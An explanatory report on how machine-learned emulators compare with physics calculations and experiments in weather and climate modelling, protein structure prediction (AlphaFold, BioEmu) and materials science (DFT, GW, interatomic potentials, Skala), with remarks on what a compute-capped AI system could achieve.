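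All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather. But according to the group's website, envfluids, the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any it had trained on. It showed more promise when strong cyclones were missing from only one region, because it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. The experiment used one deterministic model that is now several years old, so newer models might extrapolate better. Still, one version's failure on the most dangerous storms could not be predicted from the average scores, which is a weakness of ordinary testing.

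Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation. They studied only temperature in a single year, and temperature is smoother and easier to sample than cyclones or extreme rain. Their evidence shows that any such limit does not yet make AI worse than the physics ensemble at forecasting record heat.

Climate emulators face a harder version of the problem, because people use them to study conditions that nobody has observed. Chaos matters less than in weather forecasting, because climate models estimate averages and probabilities, but they must respond correctly to causes such as rising carbon dioxide.

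Beucler and colleagues describe how versions of ACE2 passed some tests of this and failed others. One version, trained on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, reproduced a climate with triple the present level, including its extreme rainfall. But when the researchers quadrupled the carbon dioxide suddenly, the emulated atmosphere adjusted fully within about 90 days. It should have taken much longer because the ocean warms slowly. The rapid change also violated conservation of energy.

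Another version was trained on a simulation of recent history, in which carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together, so it had little basis for separating their effects. When the researchers supplied the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the emulator showed too little warming.

The developers largely fixed these faults by adding simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random while sea temperatures changed. The new emulator needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier version, so the variety of the samples mattered more than their number. But the added samples came from brute-force simulation with SHiELD, the physics model that ACE2 imitates. A system under a compute cap would need either enough compute allowance to run SHiELD or operators willing to supply the results.

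## Proteins: does the shortcut come from physics or from stored experiments?

Most weather emulators learn from data that physics models helped produce. AlphaFold 2, the network Yudkowsky cited against sceptics, learned mainly from laboratory measurements. It predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the protein folds.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Amino acids come in 20 standard types, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. Simulating the path the chain takes as it folds usually needs far more computation than predicting where its atoms end up. Medicine also depends on how the folded protein moves and what it binds to, since most drugs work by attaching to a protein. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final structure, and part of its saving in computation comes from not calculating the folding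 path.

### Why folding looked intractable

In the late 1960s the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein cannot find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

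The puzzle goes away if a protein can fold partway and keep its progress. If each amino acid could settle into place independently of the others, 100 of them would need at most 300 trials. Real proteins are somewhere between that case and a random search through every possible shape. Forces within the chain make some partly folded shapes more stable than others, which steers the chain towards its final structure.

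In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton found a more formal reason for pessimism. They analysed a simplified protein made of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the best fold puts as many pairs of these beads as possible next to each other. Berger and Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard. But their proof covers every possible sequence of beads, including artificial ones that encode other hard problems, and not just sequences like those of natural proteins, which evolved to fold reliably.

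A protein that folds quickly in nature can still be very slow to simulate. The standard method, *molecular dynamics*, calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 10¹² steps (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*). Microsoft Research's recorded talk *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* gives the example of a tiny protein for which simulating one microsecond took two days on a modern GPU. At that speed, a millisecond would take more than five years.

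D. E. Shaw Research built a special-purpose supercomputer, Anton, for these calculations and used it to simulate 12 small proteins for long enough that each folded and unfolded roughly ten times. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) gives the computing time for these simulations as 2,000 GPU-hours for the protein Chignolin and more than 100,000 for NTL9. AlphaFold 2's network typically needs only minutes on one GPU for a protein of a few hundred amino acids. This comparison overstates AlphaFold 2's advantage, because the simulations also show the folding path and the unfolded shapes.

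### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A search program finds related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that corresponding amino acids are in the same column.
2. The program also looks for related proteins whose structures are already known. AlphaFold 2 can use up to four of these as templates.
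3. The first part of the network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two are positioned relative to each other.
4. The second part turns this table into a three-dimensional structure. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then repeatedly moves and rotates them.
5. The network takes its own prediction as a new input and refines it several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

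The related sequences contain clues about the protein's shape because a mutation in one of two touching amino acids may do harm unless the other changes too. So if two positions tend to change together across many species, their amino acids are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. The network combines many such clues and learns to make them geometrically consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.

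The developers trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the laboratory structures. The new network was considerably more accurate, without any new experiments.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relatives among the training structures. The median error was 1.46 ångströms.

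Structure prediction has since become routine. In *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026), Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues consider the problem of finding a protein's main structure largely solved. Newer networks also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

### The experiments behind the training data

When AlphaFold 2 came out, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins, each taking months to years. Even at six months each, that is 50,000 years of work. The Protein Data Bank now holds more than 250,000 structures. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $25 billion, though that estimate is very rough because some structures are much harder to determine than others.

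Evolution provided a second store of results. Biologists know billions of protein sequences, and each protein presumably worked well enough for its host organism's ancestors to survive. No laboratory could have tested that many mutations over that much time.

Much of AlphaFold 2's saving therefore comes from amortisation. But the next best method in CASP14 had almost three times the error, and stored experiments cannot explain that gap because the structures and sequences were public. Some of the gap may come from DeepMind's greater computing resources, but much of it must come from a better network and better training. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, similarly credits both decades of experimental work and the neural-network methods that DeepMind added.

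The network also extends the experimental data to many more proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 extended predictions to nearly all human proteins, although some predictions are much less reliable than others.

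### Has the network learned physics?

AlphaFold 2 should work on proteins unlike any in its training data if it has learned the physical rules that make one structure more stable than another, but it should fail on them if it mainly matches new sequences to stored structures.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, found evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned something like physics. They gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate structure as a template, but no related sequences. They also hid the template's own sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. They then checked whether the network was more confident when the candidate was closer to the true structure.

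For 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each, the average correlation between AlphaFold 2's confidence ranking and the true ranking was 0.925, where 1 is perfect. A network that other researchers had built for this purpose scored 0.831, and a hand-designed energy function scored 0.760. AlphaFold 2 also beat every competing method at picking good candidates for the CASP14 proteins. Those proteins were new when the contest began, so memory of their structures is unlikely to explain the result.

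But when Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 neither related sequences nor a template, its own predictions were poor. Their average similarity to the true structures was 0.408, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and scores below 0.5 usually indicate the wrong overall fold. So AlphaFold 2 could recognise a good structure but usually couldn't find one unaided. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that the related sequences solve the search problem by getting the network close enough to the right answer to refine it.

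A system that lacks those sequences has to replace them with computation. Roney and Ovchinnikov tried this by using one copy of AlphaFold 2 to generate candidate structures and another to score them, then adjusting the candidates to raise the second copy's confidence. This substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, but the search sometimes got stuck on a bad structure.

*Fold-switching* proteins are a harder test because they change between two stable structures. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. The training data probably included both structures of most of them, but more than 280,000 predictions captured both for only 32 of the 92. For seven other proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 further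 predictions produced only one success.

They also used AlphaFold 2 to judge which of a protein's two structures was more stable, much as Roney and Ovchinnikov had used it to judge candidates. It did no better than chance, and was right half the time.

Their most direct evidence of memorisation comes from RfaH, a bacterial protein. One end of RfaH forms a bundle of helices when attached to the rest of the protein, but folds into flat sheets when isolated. They gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, without any related sequences, and all 25 predictions were helical. This matches the structure of the whole protein in the training data but is wrong for the isolated piece.

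The two studies can be reconciled, because a network could learn to recognise realistic structures without learning to calculate small differences in energy. A bad candidate often has faults that make it unlike any real protein, whereas both structures of a fold-switching protein are real and may differ little in stability. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for a score that is best near the true structure, not for a literal physical quantity.

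Fold switching is a demanding test, and probably an unusual one. The 2026 review by Chakravarty and colleagues cites an estimate that up to 5% of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* may switch folds. But the same weakness can affect other proteins. Two versions of the human protein BCCIP have sequences that are about 80% identical but very different measured structures, and AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict nearly the same structure for both. However, one version was attached to another protein when it was measured, so its shape when alone may be different.

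AlphaFold 2 also does little to show how a protein moves between structures. The 2024 study examined about 1,400 predictions for a bacterial enzyme with two stable folds and two known intermediate shapes. Some predictions matched each stable fold, but none matched either intermediate.

### Binding sites that should no longer work

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict a protein's structure together with that of a small molecule bound to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of such molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report these figures in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, and then test what the models predict when the binding site no longer makes physical sense.

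The researchers began with CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They used a computer to replace all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched ATP. They then gave the altered sequences to four models, including AlphaFold 3, and ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
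|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the binding site |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All keep ATP there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0% | Two keep ATP fully inside; the others still favour the site |
| Amino acids with contrasting properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original site |

Some of the predictions even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation suggests ATP would often stay bound after that change, but the predictions for the other two replacements clearly failed.

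Masters and colleagues repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein complexes. More than half of the molecules the model had placed correctly stayed in the same position after each type of change. The researchers suggest that the stored data are part of the reason. A search for sequences related to the altered protein will probably find the same relatives as before, so the model receives much the same evolutionary evidence, which describes a binding site that no longer exists.

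The models did respond to some physical changes. When Masters and colleagues altered a glucose molecule step by step so that it fitted its binding site less well, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first change, which they count as the correct response. But moving the molecule isn't necessarily a sign of better physics, because in their own simulation it still stayed bound 81% of the time after the first change and came loose only after the second.

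These faults matter for drug discovery because researchers often want to know about molecules unlike any that laboratories have studied. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on how similar a test case is to their training data. In some failures the model never generated the correct position, and in others it did but ranked a wrong one higher. Using more computation when running a model could help it generate more candidates, but would not correct a faulty ranking.

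A single measurement can sometimes help more. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a protein complex of about 4,000 amino acids that the model got badly wrong, with an error of 71.2 ångströms. Giving the model one point of contact between two of the chains reduced the error to 5.0 ångströms.

### Emulating how proteins move

BioEmu is an emulator that predicts the range of shapes a protein takes at equilibrium, when the mix of shapes has settled. Microsoft introduced it in 2024, and Lewis and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2025. BioEmu uses part of AlphaFold 2 to process the protein's sequence, and a second network then turns random noise into a structure in 30 to 50 steps. Repeating this with different noise gives thousands of structures, and the share with a particular shape estimates how much of its time the protein spends in that shape.

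The developers trained BioEmu first on structures predicted by AlphaFold, then on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics covering thousands of proteins, and finally on over 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. BioEmu took from under a minute to about an hour on one GPU to generate 10,000 structures for each of the 12 proteins that D. E. Shaw Research had simulated on Anton. The Anton simulations took 10,000 to 100,000 times more computation.

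Accuracy here means getting the proportions right. The ratio of the time a protein spends in shape A to the time it spends in shape B is

p_A / p_B = exp(ΔG / k_BT)

where ΔG is the free energy of B minus that of A, and k_BT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. BioEmu's typical error in ΔG is just under 1 kilocalorie per mole, enough to change the ratio by a factor of about five. A protein that really divides its time equally between two shapes might appear to spend 84% of it in one of them. That is a large error for some purposes, but Lewis and colleagues note that different versions of molecular dynamics disagree by about as much.

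They also tested whether what the network learns from some proteins applies to others. For each of the 12 Anton proteins, they trained a version of the emulator on simulations of the other 11 and tested it on the one left out. Before this training, the network could find the folded structure but did poorly on the full range of shapes. Afterwards, its average error was 0.74 kilocalories per mole. Because it had no simulation of the protein it was predicting, the network must have learned something general about how proteins behave.

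Lewis and colleagues describe BioEmu as a way to spread the work of simulations and experiments over many later uses. The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how many uses that takes. At two days per microsecond, 200 milliseconds of simulation would take 9.6 million GPU-hours. If each use of BioEmu replaces a simulation of 100,000 GPU-hours, as for NTL9, it breaks even after about 96 proteins. If each use replaces only 2,000 GPU-hours, as for Chignolin, it takes about 4,800. These estimates leave out the computation for training and all the laboratory work, and simulation speeds vary a great deal with the protein and the hardware.

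The break-even point can come this early partly because the training simulations were short. One large group covered 1,100 protein segments with 46 milliseconds of simulated time, or about 42 microseconds each. Exploring one protein's full range of shapes usually takes 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. BioEmu apparently combines incomplete information from many proteins, so it does more than store finished answers.

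### Tests on less familiar proteins

BioEmu models a single protein chain at one temperature, without cell membranes or drug molecules, and does not predict how quickly the protein changes shape. Even within this narrow scope, independent tests have found that its performance varies widely between tasks.

Zha and colleagues compared BioEmu with simulations that were not in its training data. For 39 of 50 proteins, it identified the most flexible parts of the chain well. It did much worse on mutations. In three proteins linked to cancer, its predictions could not distinguish mutations that drive the disease from harmless ones.

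They also tested ten proteins that change shape when another molecule binds to them. BioEmu produced both shapes for nine of them, but it favoured the bound shape in every case, even though no other molecule was present and the unbound shape should have been more stable. The bias closely matched the mix of shapes among similar proteins in the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold's database. Laboratories often study proteins with a drug or other molecule attached, so BioEmu seems to have partly learned which shapes biologists choose to measure.

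Users may also get no answer. *Folding without glutamine* used BioEmu to generate 50 structures for each of 600 proteins and discarded the unrealistic ones, which left no usable set for 103 of the proteins.

Proteins designed by people are a good test of how much an emulator depends on evolutionary data, because they have no natural relatives. *CoMoFlow* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses a protein's known structure, instead of related sequences, to predict how the protein fluctuates. On designed proteins, CoMoFlow matched molecular dynamics better than similar networks did. This suggests that evolutionary data are less important once the structure is known. However, CoMoFlow was trained on simulations of natural proteins of only 100 nanoseconds each, too short to show most large changes of shape.

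BioEmu2, which Microsoft researchers described in November 2026, removes several of the original's restrictions. It handles groups of proteins, DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, and it can predict how a structure will change over a chosen interval. One experiment tested whether a flexible piece of protein would find its binding site on a larger protein and fold into it. The longest steps were 5 microseconds, each equivalent to about five billion steps of molecular dynamics. The piece bound and folded in 78% of 500 runs, which together covered more than three seconds of simulated time.

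For proteins and protein complexes, the new model found only around half of the states that molecular dynamics found. Gastegger and colleagues say they have not established how accurately it predicts the speed of slow processes, such as folding and the slower kinds of binding. Checking those predictions would require very long simulations or new experiments.

The original BioEmu is still more accurate than BioEmu2 on single proteins. Gastegger and colleagues think this is because the developers trained the original, but not yet BioEmu2, on laboratory measurements of stability. If they are right, the operators of an AI system under a compute cap could improve its protein predictions considerably by giving it more measurements, without needing a larger computer to run it.

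## Materials: can an emulator beat the calculations it learned from?

AlphaFold 2 learned mostly from experiments, but most emulators in materials science learn from approximate quantum calculations. They can copy the errors in those calculations, as the atmospheric emulator ACE can copy errors in SHiELD. If an emulator could never be more accurate than the calculations it learned from, a system under a compute cap would have to run more demanding calculations whenever it needed more accuracy.

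### From the wavefunction to the electron density

Most properties of a material depend on its electrons, whose behaviour follows the Schrödinger equation. The solution, called the wavefunction, has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a grid of 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all, one electron needs 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a million, because every position of the first can occur with every position of the second. With K points in each direction, N electrons need K³ᴺ numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so the smallest unit of table salt needs 10⁸⁴ numbers on the 10-point grid, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

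Density functional theory (DFT) instead works with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. In principle, an exact formula gives the lowest energy from the density alone. But nobody knows one part of that formula, the *exchange-correlation functional*, which covers the quantum effects that make electrons avoid one another.

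Physicists therefore approximate it. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, explain that users must choose among hundreds of approximations. None is reliably accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists need to predict experiments.

The simplest common approximation, LDA, uses only the density at each point. PBE, which many materials databases rely on, also uses how quickly the density changes from place to place. With either one, the computation grows roughly as N³. *Hybrid* functionals such as HSE are usually more accurate, but they take much more computation because they also use information about individual electrons.

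### The band-gap example

A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Band gaps calculated with LDA and PBE are usually much too small. A more accurate method, GW, models how the other electrons respond when one leaves or enters the material. The computation in standard GW grows as N⁴.

To see the effect of the extra power of N, suppose a 128-core computer needs one minute for a basic DFT calculation with 100 electrons, and GW takes N times as long.

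| Electrons | Basic DFT (N³) | Standard GW (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Computer scientists count both methods as efficient because their running time grows only as a power of N. But someone with a fixed amount of computing power still can't run GW on 10,000 electrons.

That was a fair picture of the standard algorithm, but better ones now exist. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of GW whose computation grows as N³ log N or N²·⁴. The team's own version uses random sampling, and its computation grows almost in proportion to N. Using 1,024 A100 chips, the team calculated the band gap of a silicon cluster with 1,344 electrons in 27 minutes. A cluster with 35,144 electrons took about 91 minutes, not counting the initial DFT calculation. The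 chips are perhaps a few thousand times faster than the 128 cores in the example, so the algorithm accounts for most of the improvement. A single A100 could do the larger calculation in about 65 days.

Random sampling gives one electron energy at a time, with a statistical error of up to 0.03 electronvolts (eV). Other new versions avoid sampling. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the N⁴ steps to N² or better and is already faster than the standard one for systems of fewer than 100 atoms. *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) describes a complete calculation for semiconductors one layer thick, which takes about 24 hours on a laptop.

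All these gains came from better algorithms, not emulators, and they did not make GW itself more accurate. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) reports that GW band gaps differ from measured ones by an average of 0.28 eV on a benchmark of 132 materials. The average error for PBE is 1.13 eV. Most materials in the paper's own collection have gaps between 1 and 3 eV, so even GW is often wrong by 10% or more.

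### Learning the forces between atoms

Many questions about materials depend on how atoms move, such as when a metal melts or how fast ions cross a battery. Molecular dynamics can answer them, but with DFT every step needs a new electron calculation. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy directly from the positions of the atoms:

E = Σᵢ ε_θ(surroundings of atom i)

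Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

Here ε_θ is the energy that the network with weights θ assigns to one atom, given its neighbours. The force Fᵢ on atom i follows from how the total energy changes as the atom's position rᵢ changes. Developers train the network on DFT energies and forces for many atomic arrangements. The method is a form of coarse-graining because it leaves out the electrons and keeps only their effect on the atoms. Each atom's energy depends only on atoms within a short distance, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

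*ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) describes a family of potentials built for speed. One of the smaller ones can simulate 10,000 copper atoms for a nanosecond, or a million steps, in under 15 minutes on one GPU. An established potential called MACE-OMAT-0 would need about nine days. The same block of copper has about 110,000 outer electrons, and if the DFT times in the table kept growing as N³, a single DFT step would take about 2,500 years.

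Most of the computation behind these potentials went into the training data. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, released more than 110 million DFT calculations on inorganic materials. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes a dataset from the technology company Meta, with more than 140 million calculations on about 83 million molecular systems of up to 350 atoms, using a computationally demanding hybrid functional. The molecular calculations took billions of core-hours, and a machine with 100,000 cores would need nearly 14 months for each billion.

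Training takes far less compute. The largest ILMlip model needed 35 GPU-hours, well under 10²¹ FLOP. Another leading potential, PET-OAM-XL, needed more than 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP if they ran at full speed. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a run the size of PET-OAM-XL's but not for one the size of ILMlip's, although the two models learn from similar DFT datasets.

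Meta's UMA models cover both molecules and materials. In one set of tests in *UMA* (2025), the largest of the three versions had lower errors than the smallest on all ten measures, but the medium version did best on tasks that involve moving the atoms step by step to a low-energy arrangement. The small general version did about as well on molecules as a small version trained only on molecules, so one network can cover several branches of chemistry without losing much accuracy.

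### What a high benchmark score means

Researchers usually rank general-purpose potentials with Matbench Discovery, which asks them to classify about 250,000 hypothetical crystals as stable or unstable. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. The main score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of crystals the model labels stable that really are, and R is the share of the stable crystals that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Hänseroth and Dreßler report that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years. The leader in November 2026 was DPA-4.1-MAX-OAM-PFT, which took 3,600 GPU-hours to train. The largest ILMlip model scored 0.91 with about a hundredth of the training time.

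Some of the progress came from larger datasets. The benchmark has a separate ranking for models that use only a standard training set. The best version of the model in *DPA4* (2026) scored 0.865 under that restriction.

The benchmark also reports how much a model speeds up the search for stable crystals, which *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) defines as the acceleration over brute-force search. If one candidate in six is stable and 90% of a model's choices are stable, each choice is 5.4 times as likely to succeed as a random one. Even a perfect model could reach only a factor of six with those candidates. A model can reduce the computation per candidate by a far larger factor than it reduces the number of candidates that someone still has to test.

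A potential can classify crystals well and still get their behaviour wrong. Heat conduction depends on how the energy curves as atoms vibrate, which is harder to predict than the energy itself. The error for heat conduction, where 0 is perfect, is 0.08 for the leading model, 0.22 for the largest ILMlip model and 0.63 for a small one. The benchmark's combined score therefore weights heat conduction at 40%. *FACTO* (2026) also reports newer scores for molecular dynamics and pairs of atoms.

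The correct answers about stability in Matbench Discovery come from DFT, so even a perfect F1 score would show agreement only with DFT.

### The accuracy ceiling

An emulator's error has two parts:

emulator − nature = (emulator − DFT) + (DFT − nature)

A better network or more DFT data can reduce the emulator's error relative to DFT, but not DFT's own error. If DFT makes a liquid 10% too light and the emulator matches DFT to within 1%, the emulator's liquid will be 9–11% too light. The two errors sometimes cancel, but a developer cannot count on that.

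The ILMlip potentials underestimate the densities of molten alkali chlorides by 11–18%. Hänseroth and Dreßler attribute part of this error to the training data, which were calculated with a version of PBE that leaves out a weak attraction between atoms and is known to underestimate the density of such liquids. The same family of potentials did better on melting points, with one model's predictions for seven metals and salts off by 58 kelvin on average.

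A more elaborate functional does not always make DFT more accurate. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) compares DFT with quantum Monte Carlo, a more accurate method that uses random sampling, and finds that more elaborate functionals bring minimal benefit for copper. Emulators trained on calculations with any of these functionals would have similar faults.

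A network trained only on DFT results can make DFT faster but not more accurate. This is a common objection to machine learning in this field, but developers can avoid the limit by training on data more accurate than DFT results.

### Learning from measurements

Carvalho and colleagues trained a network to predict the error in a calculated band gap:

corrected gap = DFT gap + predicted error

The study used 752 materials with measured band gaps and held out a fifth of them for testing in each of five random splits. The correction cut PBE's average error on the held-out materials by 49%, to 0.47 eV. It cut the error of HSE06, a hybrid functional, by 19%, to 0.45 eV. After correction, PBE was nearly as accurate as HSE06, despite being the simpler functional.

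They then applied the correction to the 132 materials in the GW benchmark. The computation figures in the table are relative to PBE and are only a rough guide, since they depend on the size of the system.

| Method | Average error (eV) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 1.13 | 1 |
| Corrected PBE | 0.41 | about 1 |
| HSE06 | 0.46 | 100–1,000 |
| Corrected HSE06 | 0.35 | 100–1,000 |
| GW | 0.28 | 1,000–10,000 |

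More than a quarter of these materials were in each network's training set. On the others, the corrected errors were 0.48 eV for PBE and 0.40 eV for HSE06. The network is clearly more accurate than the PBE calculations it starts from and nearly as accurate as HSE06, but less accurate than GW.

The measurements also limit accuracy, because they disagree with each other. For the 249 materials with more than one published band gap, the highest and lowest values differed by a median of 0.20 eV. The network did worse with a larger but less reliable collection of 3,619 materials. The method is weakest on materials with wide gaps, such as magnesium oxide, whose DFT errors are larger than those in its training data.

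### Learning from more exact calculations

The other way past DFT's limits is to emulate a more accurate calculation. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the GW Self-Energy Operator for Real Materials*, trained a network on GW-type calculations for 1,745 materials one or a few atoms thick. Once DFT has finished, the network takes about 3 seconds on one GPU machine, while the calculation it replaces takes 42 minutes on 256 ordinary processors. Its average error was 0.029 eV for a simplified form of GW. For a fuller form, with only 433 materials available, the error was 0.060 eV, which fell to 0.042 eV when the network was trained on the simplified form first.

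These differences are measured against GW, not experiment. They are much smaller than GW's error of 0.28 eV on ordinary materials, so a better network would do little to improve agreement with experiment. The network is more accurate than DFT because it was trained on GW results, which are more accurate than DFT's. *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting QSGW Band Gaps* (Takano, Kotani and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with 1,516 materials, using LDA results to predict the gaps from another form of GW.

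Microsoft's Skala is the most ambitious attempt to bring the accuracy of compute-heavy calculations to ones that need less compute. It is a neural network that serves as the exchange-correlation functional inside an otherwise ordinary DFT calculation. The known parts of the formula still supply most of the energy, and the network only has to learn the part that physicists have had to guess.

Skala is a network with only about 385,000 weights. For each point on a grid, it receives the same basic information about the electrons as simpler functionals, which treat each point separately. Skala also passes information between the points around each atom, which lets it learn how the electrons in one place affect the energy in another. This step cut the average error roughly in half.

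Microsoft trained Skala-1.1, the current version, on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from wavefunction methods accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole. The computation for the best known of these methods grows as N⁷, where N is the size of the molecule, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 128. This restricts the method to small molecules. DFT with Skala can handle much larger ones because its computation grows as N³.

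In the first stage of training, the network learned from electron densities that an older functional had produced. In the second, it learned from densities it had helped calculate, because in use it has to help find the density as well as the energy. Luise and colleagues checked that both the energies and the densities improved during the second stage, so the network was not getting good energies from bad densities.

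Skala was tested on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after matching molecules of more than two atoms were removed from its training data. Its weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.23 for the best hybrid functional tested and 7.25 for r²SCAN, which takes about as much computation as Skala. Skala had the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, its error was 0.92 on the 183 molecules that standard wavefunction methods handle well and 1.23 on all 200.

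On a GPU, the part of the calculation that Skala replaces took at most 30% longer with Skala than with r²SCAN. Hybrids took three to six times as long as Skala. Some newer functionals that include neural networks score as low as 2.47 on GMTKN55, but their developers trained them on parts of that collection.

Skala therefore beats the kind of calculation it runs inside, but not the wavefunction methods it learned from. Its good results are mostly limited to main-group chemistry, which excludes transition metals such as iron and copper. Its training data contain little about those metals and almost nothing about molecules whose electrons interact so strongly that standard wavefunction methods fail. Skala uses an older correction formula for weak attractions between distant atoms.

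### From molecules to solids

Skala was trained only on molecules and single atoms, so solids are a good test of how well it generalizes. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026), Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues added Skala to CP2K, a widely used simulation program, and applied it to crystals without retraining.

Skala's average error for 13 forms of ice was 1.16 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.3 kilocalories per mole. For the band gaps of 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.41 eV for LDA, 1.18 eV for PBE and 0.435 eV for HSE. Skala's training data included inner electrons, and when the researchers left these out to simplify the calculation, its band-gap error rose to 0.78 eV.

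Skala was less successful at predicting how far apart the atoms in a crystal should be. In all ten solids tested, it predicted too small a repeating unit, by about 1.6% on average. The consistent direction of the error suggests that Skala makes atoms in solids attract one another too strongly. Pototschnig and colleagues think the missing training data may be part of the cause.

*Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026), from a rival project, criticises Skala for giving up exact mathematical rules the true functional must obey. It argues that physics-based designs matter more for solids because accurate training data are much harder to get. Skala has a few of these rules built in. It also learned to obey another in tests on several atoms, but only after training on the full dataset. This suggests that data can partly replace built-in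 rules, and that the rules are worth keeping where data are scarce.

Luise and colleagues expect Skala to produce better training data for interatomic potentials. Potentials trained on that data could be more accurate than today's without taking more computation to run. Somebody would still have to do the wavefunction calculations first, and then a great many DFT calculations with Skala.

### When atoms leave their usual positions

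Potentials can also fail to match DFT itself when atoms are in arrangements unlike those in the training data. Deng, Persson, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found that three well-known potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, all predicted energies and forces that were too low at surfaces, around defects and along the paths that ions take through a crystal.

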